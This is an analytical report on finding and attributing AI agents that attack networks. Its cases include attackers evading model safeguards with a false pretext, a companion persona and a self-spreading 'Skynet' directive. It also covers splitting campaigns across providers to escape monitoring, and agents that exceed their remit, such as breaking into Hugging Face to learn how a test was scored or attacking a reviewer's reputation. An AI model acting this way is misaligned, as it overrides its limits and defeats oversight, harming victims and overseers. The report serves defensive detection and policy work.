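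The operators had told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences, so anyone reading the logs who relied on that stated purpose would have mistaken the campaign for authorised testing. Anthropic concluded that it was espionage, which fits its finding that the agents sorted stolen data by intelligence value and the signs that the operators passed their access on to other teams. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, but publishes no evidence for the link.

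Anthropic notified affected organisations and does not mention any that had already noticed the attack. Irregular, a company that tests AI systems under attack, suggests in *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* that a victim might not notice because each command resembled one a busy engineer inside the organisation might run, and only the sequence of commands revealed the attack.

The provider's view was incomplete too, because Anthropic could see only what the operators did with Claude. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery. The operators had to check its claims, and an investigator reading the same logs would have to check them too.

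### An operation exposed by its own agent

Unit 42 had a much fuller view of a campaign it described in July 2026, because the attacking agent made a mistake. The operator used the messaging app Telegram to direct Hermes Agent, an open-source harness running on the Chinese model DeepSeek. In response to one command, the agent started a file server in the operator's home directory, which put the operator's whole workspace online, including passwords for AI services, lists of targets and the agent's logs.

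The operator had tried to break into more than 460 systems, sometimes with the agent and sometimes by hand. Unit 42 confirmed that data had left three organisations and that the operator had run commands on 11 other systems. All of these successes came from the manual attacks.

The logs contain one autonomous session from 7 May. The agent tried to exploit a known weakness in a program for building AI applications. It found 84 installations but could not break into any of them. It judged the program too minor to pursue further, compared ten product families and switched to a more widely used program, which had 25,209 installations in China. The agent sampled about 100 of these and checked around 40, of which three were running vulnerable versions. It still could not get in because the web forms it needed required a login, and the recovered record ends there.

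Unit 42 concludes that autonomous attacks are "operationally viable" and that this one narrowly failed. Andy Piazza, who directs its threat research, was more restrained in IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign*, saying that the attackers "weren't very successful" and that most AI attacks he sees are not. The session is reasonable evidence that an agent can choose targets and abandon poor ones without help, but not that this agent could complete a break-in.

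Unit 42 used the exposed files to identify the model and harness, and to trace the operator to Zhuhai in China through two aliases and activity on the code-sharing site GitHub. The operator's aim is less clear. Unit 42 calls the operator opportunistic, but the operator also spent several days targeting a government body in Malaysia. The agent also attacked systems inside China indiscriminately, so an investigator who saw only those attempts might have doubted that the operator was Chinese.

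OpenAI noticed part of the campaign before Unit 42 shared its findings. The operator had also tried OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused some requests and that it had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. OpenAI would not have seen the calls to DeepSeek, which went directly to that model's provider.

The security company Hunt.io found another Hermes agent in a similar way the same month. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (2026) describes three open directories that the company found on a server in Hong Kong between 9 and 13 July. The files showed the agent surveying the Thai finance ministry's network on its own. Hunt.io notified the Thai authorities on 15 July. Anyone can download Hermes, so its presence in both cases is only weak evidence that they are connected.

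### An agent that ran on other people's models

Symantec's researchers set up a honeypot that looked like an AI model left open to the internet. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026), the operators of an attacking agent found it in the summer of 2026 and sent it their entire working prompt, expecting a real model to carry it out.

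The prompt told the model to look for targets, steal databases and passwords, and install software that mines cryptocurrency. It allowed up to 100,000 steps without human approval. To get past a commercial model's safeguards, the prompt described reading secret files as ordinary development work and cast the model as a companion devoted to the operator. A directive the operators called "Skynet" mode told the model to keep finding and infecting new machines. The agent would have been doing what its operators asked, although Fadilpašić (2026) calls it "rogue" in *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*.

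Few defenders will have evidence of an intruder's aim as direct as the prompt sent to this honeypot. But the honeypot did not run any of the attacker's tools, as Infosecurity Magazine (2026) notes, so the prompt shows what the operators wanted but not whether the agent could do it. The honeypot also received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most came from people or programs looking for exposed models, trying stolen keys or searching for configuration files, and these requests would have revealed far less about the senders' purpose.

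The agent was designed to use whatever model it could hijack, so it might switch between models on different companies' servers. Investigators using a classifier that recognises models by their behaviour could then mistake one operation for several. A canary might lead them to the model's owner, who would be another victim. Symantec has not identified the agent's operators.

Stolen access to AI models is common enough to have its own market. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that Mandiant, Google's incident response unit, handled several such thefts in 2026. In some cases the victim's bill exceeded $100,000 in a day, and the worst reached $1 million. Underground shops resell the access for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens.

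### Google's exploit_agent

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (16 November 2026) described a system called exploit_agent. Google had found it on an exposed staging server, a machine from which attackers prepare and run their operations. The system connected several agents to both commercial and locally hosted models. When a software maker published a security update, it compared the old and new code, worked out what the update had fixed, wrote an attack on the old version and launched it.

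Google presented this as the first time it had seen attackers automate both finding and exploiting weaknesses without a person involved. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google's analysts believe it was the first attack run from start to finish by AI. The server also held data stolen from victims, but NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google does not explicitly connect that data with any particular attack the system wrote. The operator might have taken some of it by other means, as the operator in the Unit 42 case did. A comment in one of the files described exploit_agent as a pilot.

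Google did not name a group or state. The evidence that the operator spoke Russian is comments in the code, including one about where to put the keys for AI services. Such comments are easy to fake, and a language model can write them in any language. A false flag seems less likely here than in an ordinary attack, because the operator presumably did not mean anyone to read the file, but the operator could have left it exposed on purpose. If the keys were genuine, the model providers could look up the accounts they belonged to, although the accounts might be stolen too.

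The victims' data suggested that the attacker was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. These targets don't establish the attacker's aim, since a spy, a thief or somebody testing a new tool could have chosen them. Google has not said how many victims there were, and its findings came from the attacker's server, not from a victim that had noticed an AI on its network.

### Evidence from inside a victim's network

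A defender who never sees the attacker's server has to recognise an agent by its behaviour. In July 2026 the security company Sysdig described a ransomware attack that it called JADEPUFFER. According to Fidelis Security, Sysdig assessed it as the first fully documented case of an AI agent running one by itself, from the break-in to the extortion demand. The agent went from a failed login to a working fix in 31 seconds.

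The combination of speed and problem-solving suggests an agent, because a script usually cannot solve a problem its author did not foresee, and a person would probably take longer. However, a skilled person with prepared fixes could produce the same trace. Brandefense's *Agentic Ransomware* (2026) cautions that the claim comes from a single company's report.

SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes another attack, which Google's investigators studied from the victim's side. The intruder broke into an organisation's cloud systems and assembled a group of agents from a coding chatbot and written instructions. The agents collected thousands of credentials in under six hours, fixing problems and changing internet addresses without an operator. Mandiant attributed the campaign to a suspected financially motivated attacker, but did not name them.

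Identifying the harness can mislead a defender about an agent's purpose. Help Net Security reports that several attackers have adopted open-source agents made for authorised testing. On 13 November the FBI warned that intruders had been using one of them, ARTEX, against organisations in finance, government, healthcare and other fields since at least August. A defender who recognised ARTEX in its logs would still not know whether its own organisation had ordered a test.

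Even an authorised test can reach the wrong systems. In trials that the security company NebuSec ran on decoys, ARTEX went outside its assigned targets in 6 of 36 runs. It explored its own internal network, tried to log in to its own database or contacted real websites and cloud services. @IT's *ARTEXを3分で陥落 AIハッカーを返り討ちにする“ハッカーほいほい”が有能過ぎた*, a Japanese article on the trials, reports that this happened in 2 of 18 runs with a DeepSeek model and 4 of 18 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The owner of one of those websites would have seen an unidentified agent that its operator never meant to send there.

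Human intruders can exploit the same confusion by pretending to be ordinary AI tools. Google linked a suspected North Korean group to attacks on cryptocurrency organisations in which the intruders changed the settings of Claude Code so that starting it also installed a backdoor. They also created access credentials and named them after Microsoft Copilot, another AI assistant. A security team that saw the name in its logs might have assumed that the activity came from a developer's assistant.

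### Intruders that evict one another

Google found that the server holding exploit_agent also held a script for removing other attackers' webshells, small programs that let an intruder control a web server remotely. The script is evidence of rivalry between intruders, but Google's published findings do not establish that the agent ever ran it or that any of the rivals were AI agents.

Intruders often meet because they look for the same weaknesses. In *Multiple Threat Actors Race to Exploit React2Shell Across Espionage and Criminal Operations*, Larsen reports on a serious flaw in widely used web software that became public in late 2025. Within about a week, several Chinese-linked espionage groups and a number of criminals were using it, some to install hidden access and others to mine cryptocurrency. A system like exploit_agent, which starts work as soon as a fix appears, would be competing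 with intruders like these. An intruder that arrives late has good reasons to remove the others, because a rival's mining software uses up processing power and a noisy rival may alert the owner.

Malware was removing rival malware long before AI agents existed. In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread through a flaw in Windows. A second worm, Welchia, soon entered machines through the same flaw, deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch. Its author may have meant to help, but the worm sent so much traffic searching for new machines that it disrupted networks. This report does not count Welchia as a defender because the machines' owners had not authorized it.

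Hajime, a worm discovered in 2016, infected poorly protected cameras, routers and similar devices. The Mirai malware was also taking over such devices, using them to flood websites with traffic. Hajime blocked some of the connections through which Mirai got in, and displayed a message in which its author claimed to be securing systems. Researchers found no attack code in it. But the author could still send new code to the infected devices, so their owners had to trust a stranger not to do so.

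One intruder evicting another can look like defence because eviction and defence begin with the same actions, as in the example of the deleted script. An intruder may even fix the weakness that let it in, to keep others out.

What the cleaner leaves behind is usually more informative. Suppose a firm finds that somebody has deleted a webshell. With invented numbers, it puts the probability that its hosting company did this at 60%, and the probability that a rival intruder did it at 40%. It then finds a new administrator account that nobody can explain. If such an account turns up after 5% of genuine clean-ups and 70% of evictions, the probability of an eviction rises to

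(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.05) = 0.90

Calling the hosting company might settle the matter faster. Hajime is a harder case because, although it did leave its author with access, nobody could say for certain whether the author was a rival criminal or a well-meaning vigilante.

### The outages of November 2026

People can also suspect an intruder where there is none. On 12 November 2026, a failure at Microsoft disrupted email and other workplace services worldwide. The next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, halted takeoffs across the United States. Workday's payroll software, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase also had failures within a few days.

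PBS News' *Could everything be broken?* (2026), an Associated Press article published on 15 November, connects the grounded flights and the Microsoft outage with wider unease about AI. AI agents had broken into several companies that summer, so it was not absurd to suspect another attack. But the public could see only the effects, and a large technical failure can have the same effects as sabotage.

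IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) reports that Microsoft traced its outage to a defect it had unknowingly introduced into its networking servers in July. On 12 November, a routine switch-over sent extra traffic through those servers while about 14% of them were already out of service for another reason. As some stopped responding, the rest took on their traffic and failed in turn, until more than 80% were unresponsive. Microsoft said the outage had nothing to do with cyber activity or AI agents.

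The FAA found that about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds had overloaded its old telecommunications equipment. A defender could easily have mistaken this traffic for an attempt to flood the network. Investigators focused on two sites, including a radio facility where a contractor had been installing a new router. Blocking both sites helped to stabilise the network. Airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the FAA's order. Bryan Bedford, who heads the FAA, said there was "zero evidence" of anything malicious or related to AI.

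Microsoft labelled its report preliminary, and on 14 November the FAA was still looking for the defective equipment and the root cause. An organisation may also prefer reporting a fault to admitting an intrusion. Still, both explanations are specific enough for later investigators to check, and they fit the timing and spread of the failures without assuming an attacker.

Markwayne Mullin, the Homeland Security secretary, gave a different account on 16 November. Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026) reports that he was 98% certain there had been no cyberattack and considered the incidents unrelated. But he said AI had probably caused them, citing an unnamed person in the technology industry. The theory was that AI programs were rewriting and repairing software faster than the surrounding systems could handle, and each change set off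 others.

Mullin's theory concerns damage caused by software changes that an organisation makes with AI on its own systems, not by an intruder. The theory is plausible in general, but he offered no evidence that it applied to these outages, and Bedford had said two days earlier that the FAA had found nothing related to AI. Microsoft's statement leaves slightly more room for the theory, because an outage can be unrelated to AI agents even if a programmer used AI to write the defective code months before, but nothing in the findings suggests that this happened.

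Mullin's evidence against a cyberattack was also mixed. He said officials had seen no suspicious traffic entering or leaving the affected systems, which is useful evidence if they had looked in the right places. He added that nobody had claimed responsibility, which is much weaker evidence because spies do not usually announce themselves, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not either.

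### Which intruders come to light

The published cases are a poor sample of AI intruders, because many of them became public through somebody's carelessness.

| Case | Who noticed | What gave it away | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude | Anthropic, the model provider | Sustained suspicious use | Chinese state-sponsored group, according to Anthropic |
| Campaign with DeepSeek | OpenAI in part, then Unit 42 | Refused requests, then the agent's open file server | Person in Zhuhai with two aliases |
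| Thai finance ministry | Hunt.io | Open directories on the attacker's server | Not established |
| Agent using hijacked models | Symantec | Instructions sent to a decoy | Unknown |
| exploit_agent | Google | Exposed server | Russian speaker, otherwise unknown |

In three of these five cases, outsiders found files that the attacker had left open, and in a fourth the operators sent their instructions to a decoy. The published accounts do not credit a victim with the discovery in any of them. Hugging Face detected its own intruder but did not identify who was behind it.

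Differences in detection rates can greatly distort such a sample. Suppose that 10 of 100 operators are careless, and that researchers catch half of the careless ones and 1% of the careful ones. They would find about five careless operators and one careful one. More than 80% of the published cases would then involve carelessness, compared with 10% of all operators.

Google's analysts say that current attack frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch. That may be true of most of them, but quiet agents are less likely to have been caught and studied, which limits what we can conclude about how agents behave. Defenders who recognise agents by their speed will also tend to miss an agent whose operator has told it to work at a human pace, or record it as a person. Google expects attackers to become stealthier as the tools improve.

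A careful operator could also avoid the kind of discovery that Anthropic made. Irregular points out that an operator can split a campaign between several model providers, so that each sees only reasonable-looking security tasks. The operator can also restart sessions when they begin to look suspicious and mix them with genuine defensive work. Irregular argues that no single provider, victim or government agency could then reliably reconstruct the operation. Irregular sells services that address this problem, but its argument rests on how the records are divided among these parties.

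The number of published cases may also be too high, because security companies gain attention by announcing a first. Several of the cases described here were announced this way, each with its own definition. Anthropic claimed the first large-scale attack carried out mostly without people, Sysdig the first documented ransomware attack run entirely by an agent, and Google the first automation of both finding and exploiting weaknesses. A company that looks for AI may also mistake an attack that a person ran with ordinary scripts for an AI attack.

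Decoys could provide a less biased sample of intruders than attackers' mistakes do, although careful intruders may avoid them. NebuSec opened a set of decoys to the public on 15 November 2026. They are designed to take control of an attacking tool that handles their files, so using them against a stranger could itself be an intrusion. @IT reported that the decoys recorded five confirmed sessions with AI attack tools on 30 November. Two involved ARTEX, and three involved a framework that NebuSec could not name. The sessions came two days after NebuSec published its research, so some visitors may have been curious researchers rather than criminals.

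## Expert views on monitoring for unidentified AI systems

Most of the publicly reported AI intruders were discovered because an attacker made a mistake. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) considered whether analysts could search for such systems deliberately, using public records and the methods that security companies use to track human attackers. They reviewed the literature and held anonymous interviews with 14 people from fields including AI security, AI safety and open-source investigation.

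The study has two scenarios. In one, an agent leaves the environment where its developer put it and acquires computing power, money and other resources. In the other, an organisation gives an agent legitimate access to important systems and the agent exceeds its remit. Bollinger and colleagues exclude deliberate attacks by people using AI, but a defender who has just found an unidentified agent can't tell whether someone sent it to attack or it is acting on its own.

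### What an agent without an operator would need

An agent that nobody controls still needs hardware to run on. One interviewee, a cybersecurity director, estimated that the most capable models need 8 to 16 GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing, and that some designs need 72 or more. Taking over that much hardware unnoticed would be hard, so the interviewees mostly expected such an agent to run its harness on an ordinary machine and call a model hosted by a large provider.

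| Need | Possible trace | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Jumps in processor use, unexplained cloud bills | Hardware owner or cloud company |
| A model | Repeated connections to a model provider | Network operator, model provider |
| Accounts | New domain names, security certificates and hosting | Partly public |
| Money | Card payments, cryptocurrency transfers | Payment company, or anyone for some cryptocurrencies |

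An agent's spending might be the hardest of these to notice. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent could produce 5 million tokens a day for about $75, which would hardly stand out among a provider's other customers. An agent could also avoid paying by breaking into someone else's account or misusing computing power that its operator had assigned to another job.

### The most valued traces

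Bollinger and colleagues list 12 traces and rate each for feasibility and value. Feasibility is how reliably an analyst could detect the trace with current open-source methods, allowing for attempts to hide it. Value is how much the trace would reveal. The table shows the five traces rated high in value and one rated low.

| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts in which users report misbehaviour | High | High |
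| Doing far more than the task needs, or using great skill for a trivial aim | High | High |
| Traffic to model providers | Medium | High |
| Plausible explanations that hide what the agent is doing | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections, or copies on other machines | Low, but high with legal access to private data | High |
| Continuous activity at an inhuman pace | Medium | Low |

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has tried the first method. It collected over 183,000 transcripts that people had shared online and found 698 credible incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 in which an AI seemed to be scheming, for example by deceiving its user. The monthly number rose 4.9-fold, although some of the increase could come from more people using agents and posting about them. The method depends on a user noticing something wrong and sharing the transcript,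 which a firm that finds a stranger's agent on its server doesn't have.

All three experts interviewed about behaviour thought that an attacker's output was the best clue that it was an AI agent. Human attackers tend to do the minimum, but one expert suggested that an agent might disguise a whole codebase where a person would disguise a single function. The experts would also be suspicious of an attacker that used a government's level of skill on a trivial target.

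Analysts can call work excessive only if they know what the task was, and with an unidentified agent they usually don't. An agent that searches every folder on a server may be overdoing a small job or doing a large one properly. The feasibility rating therefore seems too high for unidentified agents.

The cybersecurity director called monitoring traffic to model providers "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". A firm could do this on its own network. If a payroll server that has never used AI starts contacting a model provider every few seconds, somebody may have installed a harness on it. The firm would miss an intruder whose harness ran elsewhere and only sent commands to the server. It would also struggle to pick out an intruder's traffic if its staff used AI tools all day.

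Bollinger and colleagues are inconsistent about who could do this monitoring. They say it requires no privileged access, but they also list the traffic being monitored among signals that outsiders cannot see without access to the machine.

Continuous activity can indicate an AI agent, but it is easy to avoid. Several interviewees discussed an agent that had worked on a code-sharing site for 56 hours without a break. An operator could tell a future agent to keep office hours and take breaks. Ordinary attackers began randomising the timing of their software once defenders looked for regular intervals. Bollinger and colleagues rate the feasibility of the continuous-activity trace as medium in their summary, but rate the feasibility of timing patterns as low in their chapter on behaviour.

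The interviewees also disagreed about how to search for these traces. An AI safety researcher favoured anomaly detection, in which software learns what is normal and flags everything else, because it could catch a threat nobody had seen before. An engineer who had worked on such systems said "we never really succeeded at that" and had found that signatures written by people worked better. But people need earlier examples to write signatures, and few AI intruders have been documented.

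### How deployment changes what is visible

What an investigator can find depends on where the agent's harness and model run.

| Deployment | What outsiders might see | Who has better records |
|---|---|---|
| An organisation's own agent in the cloud | Dashboards or logs left open by mistake | The organisation and the model provider |
| An agent built into a vendor's software | The vendor's security rating and published list of components | Mainly the vendor |
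| Harness on a local machine, hosted model | Connections to the model provider | The machine's owner and the model provider |
| Harness and model on a local machine | Leaked data, or flaws in code the agent publishes | Only the machine's owner |

Outsiders see very little of a cloud-hosted agent unless somebody makes a mistake, but a court or regulator could request records from several organisations. Those records may have gaps, since some providers let business customers switch off logging. An agent built into a vendor's product may serve hundreds of clients. Each client sees only its own part of the activity, so only the vendor could notice the agent misbehaving across all of them.

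Traffic monitoring works best for the third arrangement. The operator whose files Unit 42 found was using this arrangement: the Hermes harness called DeepSeek's hosted model. When an agent runs fully locally, only the machine's owner has good records, and the owner may be the attacker.

Several interviewees doubted that fully local agents were much of a threat yet. A software engineer said that models running on consumer hardware costing less than $5,000 were "really not that smart". Matias and Zhang (2026) are more worried. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, their paper, cites a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers in which local models that anyone can download powered a worm that changed its strategy as it spread between devices. Such a worm could spread without contacting a model provider, though the demonstration doesn't establish that criminals are using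 one.

### Where comparison with human attackers fails

Analysts who discover a new Russian-backed hacking group already know a lot about what Russia wants. One investigator told Bollinger and colleagues that analysts would have no such background on a rogue agent, and compared the situation to an alien invasion. Several interviewees discussed an agent that had been instructed to get its code accepted. When a reviewer rejected the code, the agent tried to damage the reviewer's reputation. Someone who saw only the attack would probably not have guessed the reason for it.

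Bollinger and colleagues think this problem mainly concerns agents that have escaped. If an organisation deployed the agent, investigators can find out the agent's instructions, its access and the pressures on the people using it. The experts also disagreed about how strange an AI's motives would be. One said that a criminal avoiding prison and an AI avoiding shutdown are not so different. Another pointed out that researchers have not established whether current systems have goals in the way people do.

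A human campaign often lasts weeks or months, which gives analysts time to collect evidence, whereas an agent might acquire the resources it needs in hours. It could also run many copies of itself, and one expert suggested that a copy inside an organisation might cooperate with a copy outside. Human attackers often buy passwords and tools from one another in markets that investigators can watch, but an agent that did everything itself would leave no trail there.

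Investigators can try to trace an agent's lineage, meaning the company that built its model, the training the model received and the operator that deployed it. Unlike a person, an agent has no friends or colleagues to trace. Bollinger and colleagues expect the lineage to be easiest to trace soon after an agent escapes, and harder once it has its own infrastructure.

Bollinger and colleagues overstate at least one difference between rogue agents and human attackers. An interviewee predicted that a rogue agent would fix the weakness it had used to get in, so that later intruders could not use it. Bollinger and colleagues say that human attackers do nothing directly comparable, but in 2003 the Welchia worm tried to patch the machines it infected.

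One engineer thought it "futile" to look for technical differences between agents and people, and would defend against both the same way. That is reasonable advice for stopping an intruder, but less useful for predicting what the intruder will do next or finding out who is responsible.

### Checking the framework against July 2026

Bollinger and colleagues call their framework exploratory and say nobody has validated it against a real incident, because they knew of no confirmed case. They published it on 23 June 2026, 18 days before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers.

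The intrusion combined the two scenarios. The agents were taking part in a legitimate test and kept running on OpenAI's hardware and models, but they also acquired passwords, storage and machines outside the company. Bollinger and colleagues had allowed for mixed cases like this and had warned that an agent might steal what it needed instead of paying for it, as these agents did.

Watching traffic to model providers would probably not have exposed the agents, because their calls to the model were made inside OpenAI and the commands that reached Hugging Face came from other companies' machines. Public transcripts would not have helped either, because the agents' reasoning was in OpenAI's private records.

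The contrast between skill and aim fits better, since the agents carried out a sophisticated attack mainly to learn how a test was scored. But Hugging Face could not see the aim until OpenAI explained it. The pace of activity was also suggestive, since the recovered actions span nearly 108 hours, but a script or a team of people working in shifts could also have covered that period.

Unexpected outside connections were the most useful trace. The storage account and the address of OpenAI's software server helped link the two companies' investigations. Bollinger and colleagues had rated this trace high in value but low in feasibility for anyone without private data, and both companies found the evidence in private records. One case can't validate the framework, but this one suggests that an outside monitor relying on public sources would have found little evidence.

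### What should follow a finding

In October 2026 the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which contains ten voluntary practices. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but parts of it would also help the owner of a server that an agent has entered.

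The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break the limits its operator has set. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an action does not count as uninstructed if an attacker caused it, for example by planting instructions for the agent to read. The victim of an intrusion usually can't apply this definition, because someone else holds the records of what the agent was instructed to do. The victim has to treat the event as an ordinary intrusion until the operator comes forward or somebody traces the agent.

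The victim should preserve evidence before it cleans anything. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies want operators to preserve the model and its test environment to the extent an investigation requires. A victim has neither, but it can copy its logs, its disks and any files the agent left. The frequent resets that suit a defender in FlipIt would destroy some of this evidence. Preserving evidence also matters because investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident later. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that this problem came up at a NIST workshop, because an AI system may act differently under similar conditions.

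The victim should also notify the model provider, if it can identify the provider, and any company whose machines or accounts the agent used. A provider may delete its logs on a schedule, so an early request to keep them could matter more than a complete report weeks later. If the victim doesn't know who the provider is, canary tracing might help identify it.

Participants in the NIST workshop noted that an agent can work through several tools and services at once, so disconnecting one machine may not contain it and defenders also have to cancel its credentials. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that organisations unable to see what an AI has affected may suspend far more than they need to. Under the American guidance, an operator that learns of an incident should check its monitoring, network restrictions and shutdown controls before restarting the agent.

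### Rules on reporting

A victim's report would be more useful if the AI's operator had to file one too. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report after an AI breaks out. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* uses the Hugging Face intrusion to illustrate gaps in existing laws. Californian officials said the intrusion did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European Union, but the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation.

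*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a smaller incident that Anthropic reported voluntarily. An agent was supposed to fill in a practice copy of an American visa form. When the copy failed to load, the agent found the real form on the State Department's website. It submitted 20 incomplete applications between May and August 2026. Someone at the department who saw only these forms might reasonably have blamed careless applicants.

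After Anthropic's disclosure, the White House's AI task force said developers must report incidents immediately. It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process. But the guidance published the next day was voluntary. It asked companies to follow existing laws on reporting cyber incidents and to share more details about AI control incidents and near misses.

Australia is considering the firmer approach of making AI incident reports mandatory. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays reporting by The Guardian, says that an OpenAI agent gained access to data from Services Australia and three other systems in June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August but did not tell the Australian government until mid-September. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review, including one to consider mandatory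 reporting within a fixed time. It also plans to set up an AI safety regulator.

Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* proposes a standard record that countries could compare. It would cover the agent's assignment, the limit it broke, the evidence, the containment and the effects. The proposal includes near misses, such as when an agent in a British government test tried to insert malicious code into a public project and the project's maintainer refused it. An outsider could fill in most of the record but would have to leave the assignment blank, so somebody would still need to match it with the operator's version.

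These systems cover only agents whose operators come forward. Matias and Zhang therefore want independent reporting that includes open-weight models. For a fully local agent, a report from someone who encountered it may be the only outside record. Bollinger and colleagues found that existing public databases accept such reports, but no government or company has committed to investigating them. One of their interviewees said that security teams don't usually record whether an attack involved AI, because knowing this doesn't help them stop it.

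### A shared monitoring body

Bollinger and colleagues propose an international body that would watch for signs of uncontrolled AI and warn governments, researchers and the public. It would not regulate companies or respond to emergencies. Universities, charities and individual investigators could contribute evidence, and government AI safety institutes could help it obtain private data. Bollinger and colleagues suggest a budget of about $50 million for the first two or three years, mostly from charitable foundations, with a limit on any single funder's share.

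The body's main weakness would be that it could not force cloud companies to hand over logs, which are often the best evidence. One interviewee considered voluntary sharing "deeply unlikely" and thought only regulation would work. Bollinger and colleagues doubted that governments would make disclosure compulsory, so they recommended incentives for voluntary sharing, like the arrangements through which banks exchange signs of fraud. They made that judgement before the July intrusion, and the Australian proposals suggest that compulsory reporting has since become more likely, at least in some countries.

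The body could also help the systems it was looking for. If it published its methods in detail, an attacker could learn what to avoid, and its collection of private data would attract spies. Bollinger and colleagues suggest publishing the general approach and restricting access to the detailed signatures, although this would make it harder for independent contributors to take part.

### Legal responsibility when nobody intended harm

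In the Associated Press article *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?*, published in the Los Angeles Times, lawyers disagree about whether a company commits a crime when its agent breaks into another company without instructions. The main American law on hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits knowingly accessing a computer without authorisation. Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official, thinks it would be a stretch to say that AI companies intended these attacks. Even if an agent acted intentionally, he says, prosecutors would find it hard to attribute that intention to the company.

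Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, argues that the department could use existing laws against a company that tests its agents recklessly. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compares such a company to someone who keeps a tiger in an unlocked cage and may not want it to hurt anyone, but knows that it could.

In Nelson's view, much depends on what OpenAI knew. Its staff had seen warning signs in the two weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion. A prosecutor could argue that the company ignored these signs, while OpenAI could reply that its leaders had not understood them.

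American officials have not taken a consistent position. Kash Patel, the director of the FBI, suggested concentrating on people who create models to commit crimes, which would exclude most accidents. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, opposed exempting AI companies from liability. Victims might also sue, and they might not have to prove that the company intended the attack. In Australia, the review recommended considering a new offence for developers who fail to take reasonable measures to prevent harm by their models. Such an offence would avoid the argument over intent.

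None of these approaches helps a victim that cannot find the operator. Stricter liability could make identification harder, because a company that discovers its own agent was responsible would have more reason to keep quiet. Australia's proposed reporting deadlines and penalties could offset this by making silence risky too, but only if someone outside the company could eventually trace the agent to it.
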